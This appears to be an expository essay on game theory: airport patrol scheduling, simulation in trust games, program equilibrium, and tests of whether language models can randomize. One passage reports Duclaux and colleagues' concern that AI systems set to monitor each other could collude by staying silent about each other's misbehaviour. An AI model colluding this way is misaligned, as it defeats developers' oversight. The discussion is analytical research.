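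If the attacker knows the odds, the service should put its marshal on the first tour exactly half the time. Attacking flight 1 or flight 2 is then worth 3.5 to the attacker. He again breaks the tie in the service's favour and attacks flight 1, which is worth 9.5 to the service. If the marshal took the first tour any more often, he would switch to flight 2. If the attacker doesn't know the odds, the service has no reason to limit its coverage of the first tour. He will never attack flight 3 or 4, so the marshal should always take the first tour. The attacker then picks flight 2, and the service gets −2.

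Such cases seem to be rare when the attacker strikes only once. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets. The best commitment failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of the games with a single attack, and in none once the patrols had enough possible schedules. It failed much more often when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once.

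Multiple attacks make a difference because some guards are useful only as a deterrent. At some targets, an attack would be a disaster even with police present. A guard there is worth having if the attacker can see that the target is well guarded, because he may go elsewhere. If he can't see the guard, he may attack anyway, and the guard would have done more good at a target the police could save. Korzhyk and colleagues leave open what the police should do in such games when they don't know whether attackers are watching. They suggest assigning a probability to being watched and including it in the model.

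### Attackers who watch for a few days

Most real attackers probably know something about the patrol odds, but not everything. In An and colleagues' 2012 model, the attacker starts with some belief about the odds, observes where the police are on a certain number of days, updates his belief and then attacks. If there are two terminals and he has no initial opinion about the odds, then after seeing a patrol at the first terminal on k of n days, he estimates the chance of a patrol there as (k + 1)/(n + 2).

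Surprisingly, the police can do better when the attacker watches them for longer. Suppose that two terminals are worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, and the police have one patrol. If he watches for one day, he attacks the terminal where he didn't see the patrol. The police then do best by guarding the terminals almost equally often, for an average loss of just under 0.50. If he watches for two days, he will often see the patrol once at each terminal, conclude that both are equally likely to be guarded, and attack the more valuable one. The police can exploit this by guarding that terminal about 61% of the time, which cuts their average loss to 0.47.

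That plan is risky because its result depends on how much the attacker has seen. If he knew the odds, he would attack the other terminal and gain 0.60. If the police instead use the best commitment against a fully informed attacker, they lose just under 0.50 no matter what he has seen.

An and colleagues found much larger gains in simulated games with five targets, one patrol and payoffs between −100 and 100. Police who planned for a fully informed attacker did 49 points worse than they could have when the attacker had watched for one day, and 26 points worse when the attacker had watched for ten. They usually lost fewer points by misjudging the number of days, and it was better to guess too high. They lost 21 points by planning for ten days when the attacker had watched for one, and 41 by planning for one day when the attacker had watched for ten.

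These gains depend on an attacker who is slow to change his beliefs. In the simulations' standard setting, he initially thought all five targets were equally likely to be guarded, and he gave this belief as much weight as 55 days of watching. If he saw the patrol at the same target ten days in a row, his estimate for that target would rise only from 20% to 32%. The simulated police knew what he believed and could exploit it, but they gained less when he started from a better guess about the odds. An and colleagues also found a clear gain with the real payoffs from the LAX dog patrols, but they had to invent the attacker's beliefs.

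Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia responded to models of this kind in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*. They prove that in zero-sum patrol games, police who plan for a fully informed attacker do almost as well as possible against any attacker who makes a reasonable number of observations. ARMOR's simple assumption of a fully informed attacker is therefore hard to improve on when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. Adjusting the patrol odds to exploit an attacker's ignorance makes most sense when he has seen very little and the police have good reason to think they know what he expects.

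### What the evaluations measured

The main field data are records of what the police found at LAX checkpoints. Jain and colleagues compared the 15 months before ARMOR with 2008, its first full year. Drug offences rose from 4 to 30, and total violations rose substantially. In January 2009 the police found guns on seven occasions, including one when they found 22. By then they had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints that ARMOR scheduled.

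Jain and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison, because the number of checkpoints and much else changed over the period. Even in a better study, the counts would be hard to interpret, because they rise if the police catch more of the people who bring guns or drugs to the airport and fall if such people stay away. Most of those people had probably never studied the checkpoints, so catching them is weak evidence that the patrols would stop a terrorist who had.

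Other evaluations were simulations:

| What Jain and colleagues compared | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR and equal odds for dog patrols | Four games with LAX payoffs; attacker knows the odds | Three dogs scored 1.11 with ARMOR; six dogs scored −1.47 with equal odds |
| ARMOR and imitations of the old schedules | One checkpoint, five roads, random payoffs; attacker looks for patterns for up to 100 days | ARMOR did best |
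| IRIS and equal odds for air marshals | 2,571 real flights in one week, invented payoffs | Equal odds did 19% worse |

The programs were almost certain to do better in the first and last comparisons, because they calculate the odds that work best against an attacker who knows those odds, and the simulations used such an attacker. The size of the advantage is informative only if the payoffs are about right, which is hard to check because researchers can't ask terrorists for theirs. The comparison with the old schedules is a fairer test, since the attacker there had to work out the pattern from what he saw.

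Pita and colleagues checked another input, the chance of facing each type of attacker. With two types, the best odds stayed the same as one type's share varied from 10% to 90%, so the police don't need a precise figure. Jain and colleagues also mention laboratory tests in which people played the attacker. ARMOR's schedules generally did very well in these tests, although people's choices followed patterns that a different method might exploit.

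The Air Marshal Service evaluated IRIS internally, found that it met the requirements and began a pilot, but disclosed no details. Senior LAX police officers praised ARMOR, and one told a congressional committee that it was one of the reasons the airport had become safer. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled experiment. Jain and colleagues consider the continued use of the programs perhaps the most conclusive evidence in their favour. Continued use is good evidence that officers found the programs useful, not least because they no longer had to draw up schedules by hand, but it doesn't show that any attacker changed his plans.

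ARMOR had no long field trial. Jain and colleagues explain that the police would have had to alternate between old and new schedules for six months to a year while passenger numbers, politics and the attackers stayed the same. Even then, attackers respond to the security they have observed over time, so they would react differently to alternating schedules than to a permanent one. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, add that computer scientists' usual tests, such as running times and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant to such systems.

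Attacks are also too rare for us to judge the program by counting them. If an airport could expect one attack every ten years without the program, it would have about a 90% chance of no attack in a given year. Pooling many airports would give more data, but an attacker who gives up on a well-guarded airport may go to another one. A comparison between airports could then make the program look effective even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

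## A trust game in which one player can simulate the other's program

The airport police could benefit if an attacker knew their odds, and he could learn them by watching. When a program acts for one side, the other side can sometimes examine the program instead. The examination costs money, and whether it is worth the price depends on what it reveals.

Kovařík and colleagues study this with a loan. Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for $100,000. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, the investment earns $40,000, which they split equally. If the robot defects, it takes the $100,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

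| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lends | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once he has the money, Bob earns five times as much by defecting. Alice knows this, so she walks out and neither earns anything.

Bob wants her to trust him, so he gives her access to the robot's program. Before she decides, she can pay $2,000 to *simulate* the robot, by running a copy or analysing the code. The robot can't react to having been simulated. With *pure-strategy simulation*, she learns which action the robot will take, including the result of any random draw. With *mixed-strategy simulation*, she learns only the probability of each action. For the program that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, that would be one third each.

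### Simulation that reveals the draw

Suppose first that Alice can learn the draw. If she simulated every time and lent only to a cooperating robot, Bob would always cooperate, and Alice would earn 18 and Bob 20. But if Bob always cooperates, Alice can save the $2,000 by lending without simulating, and if she never simulates, Bob should defect. So in equilibrium both randomize.

Let d be the probability that the robot defects. Alice's options are then worth:

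- lending without looking: 20(1 − d) − 100d
- simulating first: 20(1 − d) − 2

Alice does equally well whether or not she simulates when 100d is 2, so Bob defects 2% of the time. Simulating then saves her from a loss of 100 one time in fifty, an average of 2, which equals its cost.

Bob earns 20 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates his program. He earns 100 by defecting if she lends without simulating, and nothing if she simulates. Alice simulates 80% of the time, which makes Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Alice averages 17.6 and Bob 20.

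Making simulation cheaper doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because her 80% depends only on Bob's payoffs, which the price doesn't affect. It makes Bob defect less often. At a price of 10 he would defect 10% of the time and Alice would average 8, while at a price of 1 he would defect 1% of the time and she would average 18.8. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. Except at a finite number of prices where the kind of equilibrium changes, the simulator's probabilities stay constant as the price changes, and the other player's probabilities change linearly.

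The old outcome is also still an equilibrium. If Bob defects at least 90% of the time, Alice would find a cooperating robot at most 10% of the time. Simulating is then worth at most 2 to her on average, so she has no reason to pay for it, and she walks out.

### Simulation that reveals only the odds

Now suppose the robot uses a random device that Alice can't predict. Bob considers replacing a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice simulates the new robot, she sees a 1% risk of losing everything, but lending is still worth 18.8 to her on average, so she lends. Bob's average rises from 20 to 20.8. If she could predict the device's output, the change wouldn't benefit Bob, because whenever she simulated the robot she would refuse the loan in exactly the cases where it was about to defect.

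Bob can lower the robot's probability of cooperating below 85%. If the robot cooperates with probability p, lending is worth 120p − 100 thousand dollars to Alice. At 85% that is $2,000, just enough to cover the simulation. But she has already paid for the simulation by the time she sees the odds, so she will lend as long as the loan itself doesn't lose money on average. This allows Bob to lower p to 100/120, or about 83.3%.

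| How often the robot cooperates | Alice's average from lending | Her average after paying to simulate | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

Bob never does better with a more cooperative robot than the one in the last row. If Alice simulates, she lends to either robot, and if she lends without simulating, he gains by defecting more often. Alice can work this out, so she expects to lose $2,000 by simulating and chooses not to. Bob then has no reason to stop at 83.3%, so he defects, Alice walks out, and both get zero.

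The argument assumes that Alice accepts every loan worth accepting once she has seen the odds. (It also assumes, as is usual in commitment games, that she breaks ties in Bob's favour.) If she could bind herself to refuse any robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time, trust would return. In one equilibrium, Bob sends a 95% robot 98% of the time and a robot that always defects otherwise, and Alice simulates 76% of the time. Her average payoff is about 11.7 and his is 24. A bank with a published lending rule might be able to bind itself this way, but a person deciding on a single loan would find it hard to refuse a good one on principle. The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it limits where the results apply.

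### Partial trust

Alice does better if she has a safer way to lend. Suppose she can register her business in a country with higher taxes and more secure banks, without the robot being able to tell whether she has. If she does, she and Bob earn only 10 each when the robot cooperates, but the robot can take only 25 when it defects.

Full trust is worth 120p − 100 to Alice, and partial trust is worth 35p − 25, so full trust is at least as good when p is 75/85 (about 88.2%) or more. If Bob's robot cooperates less often than that, a simulating Alice switches to partial trust, and Bob's average drops from about 29 to about 12. Bob therefore sets p at 88.2%, where full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice.

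With simulation at $2,000, the game now has an equilibrium in which both players profit. Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. Simulating saves her a $25,000 loss in 8% of cases, an average of $2,000, which again equals its cost. The defecting robot earns Bob $25,000 when she doesn't simulate and nothing when she does. The 88.2% robot earns him about $12,000 when she doesn't simulate and about $29,000 when she does. Because she simulates 31% of the time, both robots earn him the same average, about $17,200. Alice averages about $3,400.

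| Average for Alice and Bob in the equilibria above | No simulation | Simulation reveals the draw | Simulation reveals the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend or walk out | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Partial trust also possible | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 | 3.4, 17.2 |

Bob takes advantage of the hidden draw, but he earns less in these equilibria than he would if Alice could see it. If the robot used a pseudorandom generator, he could benefit from giving her the seed.

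Partial trust helps Alice only if it reduces her possible loss by a larger proportion than her possible gain. Lending half the money would earn her 10 or lose her 50, the same ratio of gain to loss as lending all of it. She would prefer the half loan to the full one only when p fell below 83.3%, and then neither loan would be worth making. The arrangement with the safer banks would earn her 10 or lose her 25, so it gives her a profitable alternative while the robot is still fairly reliable.

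### Which games gain from simulation

Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to a broad class of games with several levels of trust. Seeing the odds allows an equilibrium that is better for both players if some lower level of trust has a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust, and Bob earns enough from full trust that he doesn't prefer a lower level.

The robot must also be unable to see what Alice has chosen. If it could tell partial trust from full trust, Bob could have it defect whenever she trusted it partially and cooperate 83.3% of the time when she trusted it fully. Her only real alternative to full trust would again be walking out, and she would gain nothing by simulating. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games where the robot observes Alice's move before acting, simulating the odds never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. The result assumes that the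 robot never chooses a response when another would be better for one player and no worse for the other. The plain loan is a game of this kind, because the robot has something to decide only after Alice has lent.

Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose the same one of two ventures, each of which leads to a trust game. If they choose different ones, both get 0, and a player who stays out gets 1. In the trust game, if Alice trusts Bob and he cooperates, both get 20. If he defects, she gets −99 and he gets 40. Alice can instead walk out with 9 from the first venture or 10 from the second, but Bob then loses 99. Without simulation, she would walk out of either venture, so both players stay out from the start.

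If Alice can see the odds, Bob again lowers them to the point where she is indifferent between trusting the robot and walking out, which is about 91% in the first venture and 92% in the second. In the plain loan, this left her with nothing. Here she gets 9 or 10, but only if she joins the same venture as the robot, so it is worth paying to learn which one that is. For example, if simulating costs 0.9, Bob can send his robot to the second venture 90% of the time and to the first, which he slightly prefers, 10% of the time. Alice then nearly always simulates and averages 9, while Bob averages about 21.7.

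In some games, cooperation is possible only if the draw stays hidden. Suppose Bob has to put his profits in an account with a password. If Alice can predict his robot's draws, she can predict the password and take the money, so Bob refuses to deal with her. If she can learn only the odds, a randomly generated password keeps the money safe. Kovařík and colleagues add such an account to the game with partial trust. In the resulting game, simulation helps both players if it reveals only the odds, but not if it reveals the draw.

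The player who can simulate may even regret having the ability. The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues includes this game, with Alice's payoff first again:

| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, so she picks down, which gives her 2 and him 1. If simulating Bob reduces her payoff only a little, there is another equilibrium, in which he nearly always picks right and she simulates half the time and picks up without simulating the other half. She then gets slightly less than 1 and he gets 2. Her simulations let Bob commit to right, which he couldn't do when she had no way to learn his choice. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, only the simulator can benefit. The same paper gives a case where the best outcome for both players requires simulation to reduce the simulator's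 payoff somewhat, but not enough to rule out simulating.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether letting one player simulate the other's odds adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without simulation, so a fast general method exists only if P = NP. It is also NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for Alice, better for Bob, or better for their combined payoff. The proof uses games where simulation is known to make a good outcome possible, but where it is NP-hard to tell whether the players could have reached that outcome without it.

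Bob could choose any of infinitely many robots, but analysing a particular game only requires considering those that never cooperate, always cooperate, or cooperate at a rate where Alice's best response changes. With partial trust, these robots cooperate 0%, 71.4%, 88.2% and 100% of the time.

### Programs that simulate each other

In the loan example, Alice can examine Bob's program but he can't examine hers. If both players act through programs, each program may be able to read the other's code. Game theorists usually study this case with the *prisoner's dilemma*. In one version, each player either takes $1 or has $3 paid to the other player. Each does better by taking the dollar, whatever the other does, so both take it, although each would get $3 if neither did.

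Cooperation becomes possible if the players submit programs that can read each other before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a *program equilibrium*. His example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3, and a player who switched to any other program would get at most $1. However, one extra space in either program makes both defect. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, explains that people who write their programs independently would struggle to match them this closely.

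A less fragile program would respond to what the opponent does. The obvious way is to run the opponent's program and copy its action. But if both players submit this program, each runs the other and neither ever halts.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses a random number to end the regress. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. With ε at 5%, the chain is about 20 levels long on average, and fewer than one in 150 chains goes beyond 100 levels. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that result, so the first program cooperates too. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's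 previous move.

An opponent that always defects gets $4 when the ε case comes up and $1 otherwise, an average of $1.15. Defecting occasionally also earns less than always cooperating. For example, an opponent might cooperate 90% of the time, using unpredictable random numbers. Oesterheld's program runs a copy of it with fresh random numbers, so it has access to neither the real draw nor the exact odds, but it cooperates 90.5% of the time. For each percentage point of defection, the opponent gains 1 cent on average and loses 2.85 cents because the program cooperates less often. With these payoffs, cooperation remains an equilibrium for any ε below two thirds.

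If Alice lent whenever a single fresh run of the robot cooperated, Bob would do best with a robot that cooperated 62.5% of the time. She would then lose about 16 on average, even before paying for the simulation. The prisoner's dilemma is easier because defection brings only $1, while Bob can gain an extra 80 by taking the money. Kovařík and colleagues leave simulation by repeated sampling to future work.

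Other researchers have replaced simulation with proof. Their programs cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two such programs meet, a theorem in logic by Martin Löb implies that each can find the proof it needs, even though the reasoning looks circular. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) examines whether these programs cooperate with his own, and he explains to Filan that they do. In the simplest case, a program looks for a proof that its own cooperation would lead to the opponent's. It can find one when it plays Oesterheld's program, which copies whatever it does. Proof has the advantage of taking a fixed amount of work, whereas simulation takes about 1/ε steps. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove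 anything useful about a large neural network, while anyone who has the network can run it.

Simulation also makes Oesterheld's program cooperate with programs that would have cooperated anyway, so it gives up the higher payoff it could get by exploiting them. Filan finds this sad. Oesterheld is less sure, because an opponent that seems naive might be part of a strategy that punishes those who exploit it.

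### Giving mutual predictions a consistent answer

Even with unlimited computing power, two programs can't always predict each other's actions. If two deterministic programs play matching pennies, they can't both predict correctly, because the one due to lose would switch its choice and make the other's prediction wrong.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) resolves the contradiction by limiting what programs can learn about each other and allowing some answers to be random. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that a program can consult. The oracle in this paper takes a program and a probability p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The program it is asked about may also consult the oracle.

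The hardest case is a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer, whether yes or no. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers every question of this kind consistently, including questions about programs that refer to each other in circles.

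Agents that follow causal decision theory and use the oracle to compare their actions always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. In matching pennies, each agent finds heads and tails equally good, and the oracle's random answer determines which one it plays. Each use of the oracle gives an independent answer, so an agent can know the probability that the other will play heads without knowing which side the other will play.

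The full oracle is an idealization that no computer could run. For a finite set of questions that refer only to one another, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to get the answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of a specially constructed game.

Accurate predictions alone don't create trust, though. Two of these agents would still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither treats its own choice as affecting the other's. Cooperation requires a program that responds to the prediction, as Oesterheld's does.

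### Private randomness among three programs

With three players, each copy of Oesterheld's program that doesn't stop has to simulate two others, so at small values of ε the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program finds the first number below ε and simulates as many earlier rounds as there are entries before it. It runs the other programs on the same list with some of the first entries removed, so each copy has fewer rounds to simulate and the process ends.

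Because the programs share the list, they all simulate the same history and can identify the same first defector. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any possible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax payoff. Programs may also use private random numbers. When a simulated program reads its private numbers, the others receive a special mark instead of its action and can punish it, much as Nozick's predictor punishes people for tossing a coin.

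Without a shared list, a player can exploit private randomness. In an example from the same paper, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a split of 9 each whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. It can arrange its random choices so that each of the other two pirates, simulating it with separate random numbers, has at most a three-quarters chance of seeing a defection. What one of them sees is independent of what the other sees and of what the first pirate actually does. If each hires a lawyer when he sees a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces. If they defect instead, he averages about 10.66, which is still more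 than he would get by cooperating.

The two-player prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem because one program can impose the punishment alone. Cooper and colleagues show that games with more players don't need shared randomness either, if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions. In other games, no program that relies on simulation can sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's fragile copy-checking programs can.

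Oesterheld tells Filan that a rule against private randomness would sometimes be too strict. A private random number is suspicious if a player could use it to pick which of 20 places to steal from, and the others have to catch him at the right one. But people also need private random numbers to choose passwords.

### AI agents that read each other

Until recently, only people wrote programs for these games, and they did not always find the opponent's code useful. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any design could read each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

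Language models have made such code easier to use. The 2025 paper *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* found that the models write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. In Glass's game, each player writes a strategy in plain English instead of code, and a language model reads both strategies and decides whether the first player splits some money equally or keeps it all. He ran a tournament with nine strategies. Those that shared only under certain conditions scored higher than the one that always shared, and the one that always took everything came last.

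The regress also occurs when strategies are written in words. If two players each write that they will share if and only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, returned the outcome in which both share, but the strategies themselves don't guarantee it, whereas the ε rule does. Glass's payoffs also favour cooperation, since receiving a share is worth about five times what the giver gives up. The nine strategies are also a small sample of what people might submit.

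Checking an AI agent may continue to take substantial resources. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) mentions simulating an agent's source code as an example, and models trust as a decision to monitor a partner less often. In its simulations of repeated games, evolution favoured strategies that stopped checking every move. These strategies increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was large. Alice can't build up trust this way because she makes only one loan and has to simulate with a high enough probability to deter Bob.

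Most agents will see only part of each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. In the paper's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more accurate information increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model where strategies that earn more become more common.

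They also prove that information about the opponent's program can be useless. If each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, and the players don't randomize over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Bob's 99% robot was a different problem, because Alice could see the change but still had no reason to refuse the loan.

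Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about too much cooperation. Developers may use one AI system to check another, and each system may have an incentive to report the other's misbehaviour. If both stay silent, they are cooperating against the developer. Greater transparency between the systems could make this silence easier to sustain, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers control how much the systems can learn about each other.

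## Language models asked to play mixed strategies

Bob's robot in the loan game could cooperate exactly 88.2% of the time because Bob set the odds and gave it a random device. A language model also draws every word at random, but its odds come from training, so a model told to pick heads half the time may not give "heads" a probability of one half.

To be unpredictable in a game, a model has to choose the right odds and then make choices that follow them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested the two steps separately on six models. Without help, the models generally failed at both. With a random-number tool, their choices followed the odds they had chosen, but those odds were often still wrong.

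### The game and the models

Foster used an uneven version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had tried on people. One player, Row, wants to match the other, Column, who wants to mismatch. One of Row's prizes is k times a base prize, where k is 2, 4 or 8. With a base prize of $10 and k = 8, the prizes are as follows, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
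|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

Row's equilibrium odds depend only on Column's prizes, even though the $80 makes Top tempting. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column averages 20 − 10p from Left and 10 + 10p from Right. These are equal at p = 1/2, however large Row's big prize is. Column has to adjust instead, by playing Left with probability 1/k. A model that plays Top more often as k rises is therefore departing from equilibrium in response to its own prize.

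Each model played both roles, with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The prompt described a single choice against "another participant" and didn't mention equilibrium or randomizing. Foster labelled the actions with neutral letters and varied the letters and their order in 12 ways, because models often pick a certain letter or the option listed first.

Three of the models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, have public weights. They answered each version of the prompt 40 times, for 1,440 replies per role and value of k. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are commercial. They are their makers' smaller models, though Foster calls them frontier models. They answered each version 10 times, for 360 replies per role and value of k. Every reply came from a fresh conversation.

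### Working out the mix and then picking one action

When the models reasoned before answering and had no tool, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8, where the equilibrium is to play it 50% of the time. Goeree and Holt's human subjects played it 96% of the time. At k = 4, five of the models still played Top at least 97% of the time, and Gemini played it 64%.

A Column player who expects Top can play Right every time. With the prizes above, Column then averages nearly $20 instead of the equilibrium $15, and Row averages about $10 instead of $18.75.

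At k = 2, where the two actions are equally attractive, the models almost always chose the one listed first in the prompt. As Row, Gemma did this in all 1,440 replies. The models played Top about half the time only because Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. They weren't mixing, since an opponent who knew the order could have predicted almost every choice.

Foster also read 68 replies in full. All 16 Gemma replies and all 12 Qwen replies worked out the equilibrium correctly and then gave reasons for choosing a single action. One Gemma reply says that equilibrium play would mean tossing a coin, but then picks Top with the explanation "But since I have to pick one."

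This reasoning is defensible for a single play. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium odds, both actions earn the same on average, and if Column plays Left more than one time in eight, Top is better. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the opponent might know how the model tends to play. But the same reasoning led to the same action nearly every time, so an opponent who had played the model before could predict its action.

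As Row, Gemini usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it expected Row to try for the big prize, and it played Right every time at k = 4 and k = 8. If two copies of Gemini played each other at k = 8, the copy playing Row would nearly always get the smallest prize. Some of Gemini's reasoning summaries mentioned Goeree or Holt, so it had apparently recognized the experiment.

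Gemma and Haiku came closer to the equilibrium frequencies as Column. At k = 8, Gemma played Left 15% of the time and Haiku 17%, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium. The replies Foster read don't describe a deliberate mix. In some, the models chose Right because it has the larger equilibrium probability. In others, they treated the actions as tied and chose Left because it could bring the two players more money in total. The argument varied from reply to reply, much as Harper's undecided traveller acted as a chance device without tossing a coin.

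### Following stated odds

In the second task, Foster told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. Foster tested nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. The task had no opponent and no prizes.

When the odds were uneven, the models with reasoning and no tool nearly always picked the more likely letter. Gemma and Qwen each did so in all 3,840 replies, and Haiku and Gemini each did so in all 960. The exceptions were 6 of Luna's 960 replies and 46 of Nemotron's 3,840. A model that followed the odds would have picked the less likely letter about 17% of the time.

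The models' choice frequencies were off by 15 to 19 percentage points on average. Most of this error comes from their habit of favoring the likelier letter. A model that always picked that letter, and split evenly when the odds were even, would be off by 15.4 points.

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same pattern in eight models, including larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked to answer "1" with a given probability, the models almost never did so if the probability was below one half and almost always did if it was above. This happened even when a model strongly preferred a particular word. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun" over "moon" at even odds, but never chose "sun" when its stated probability fell to 49%.

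Yang and Zhang also gave five models a practical problem, in which a fragment of genetic sequence matches two genes equally well. Earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times, so the best policy is to assign such fragments to A 40% of the time. All five models worked this out but almost always answered B.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. Ten of the models failed on every distribution when each number came from a separate request.

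*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that resembles the airport patrols. The model guards four servers and can inspect one at a time. The prompt warns that an attacker adapts to its behaviour and tells it to pick each server equally often. If it did, an attacker who knew the odds would succeed 75% of the time. In 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and B 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who attacked D would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. Against the two smaller Gemini models, attackers would have succeeded 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

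### Where the bias comes from

Language models can usually state the odds that they fail to follow. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

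Raising the temperature is not a practical remedy. On some of these tasks, GPT-4o's top answer scored more than 14 points above the next. With a gap of 14, the sampler picks the top answer e^(14/T) times as often as the next at temperature T. A ratio of 7 to 3 would require a T of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. Foster found that higher temperatures made answers more varied but moved their probabilities towards one half, whatever the correct odds were.

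Much of the bias appears in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Jang and colleagues measured the error of the open model OLMo-2 through these stages. They used *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and stated probabilities and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The error rose at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit without letting it reason first. The finished model put 66% of its probability on a single digit, while the version from before this training gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

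Jang and colleagues find it plausible that training that rewards a single best answer encourages models to repeat that answer. They didn't isolate which part of the training is responsible, though, and the earlier versions of the models weren't reliable either.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested four open models on simple games, looked inside three for a mechanism, and found one for the prisoner's dilemma. In Llama-3-8B, the earlier layers push the model towards defection, then a surge towards cooperation follows, which the last layer partly reverses. They could move the model's choice smoothly from defection to cooperation by changing one internal quantity. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" trigger the surge, which disappears if the actions are called Circle and Square.

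This mechanism doesn't explain why models fail to mix. The same adjustment had no reliable effect in matching pennies. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tested four models on 12 random games with neutral labels, where the only equilibrium is mixed, and none of the models played close to equilibrium.

### Models that can see their earlier choices

A model that sees its earlier choices can correct its frequencies, but it does so predictably. Foster had the six models make ten choices in a row at stated odds, with their earlier choices visible. At even odds, five of them chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they did so by switching letters between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time. A fair coin switches half the time.

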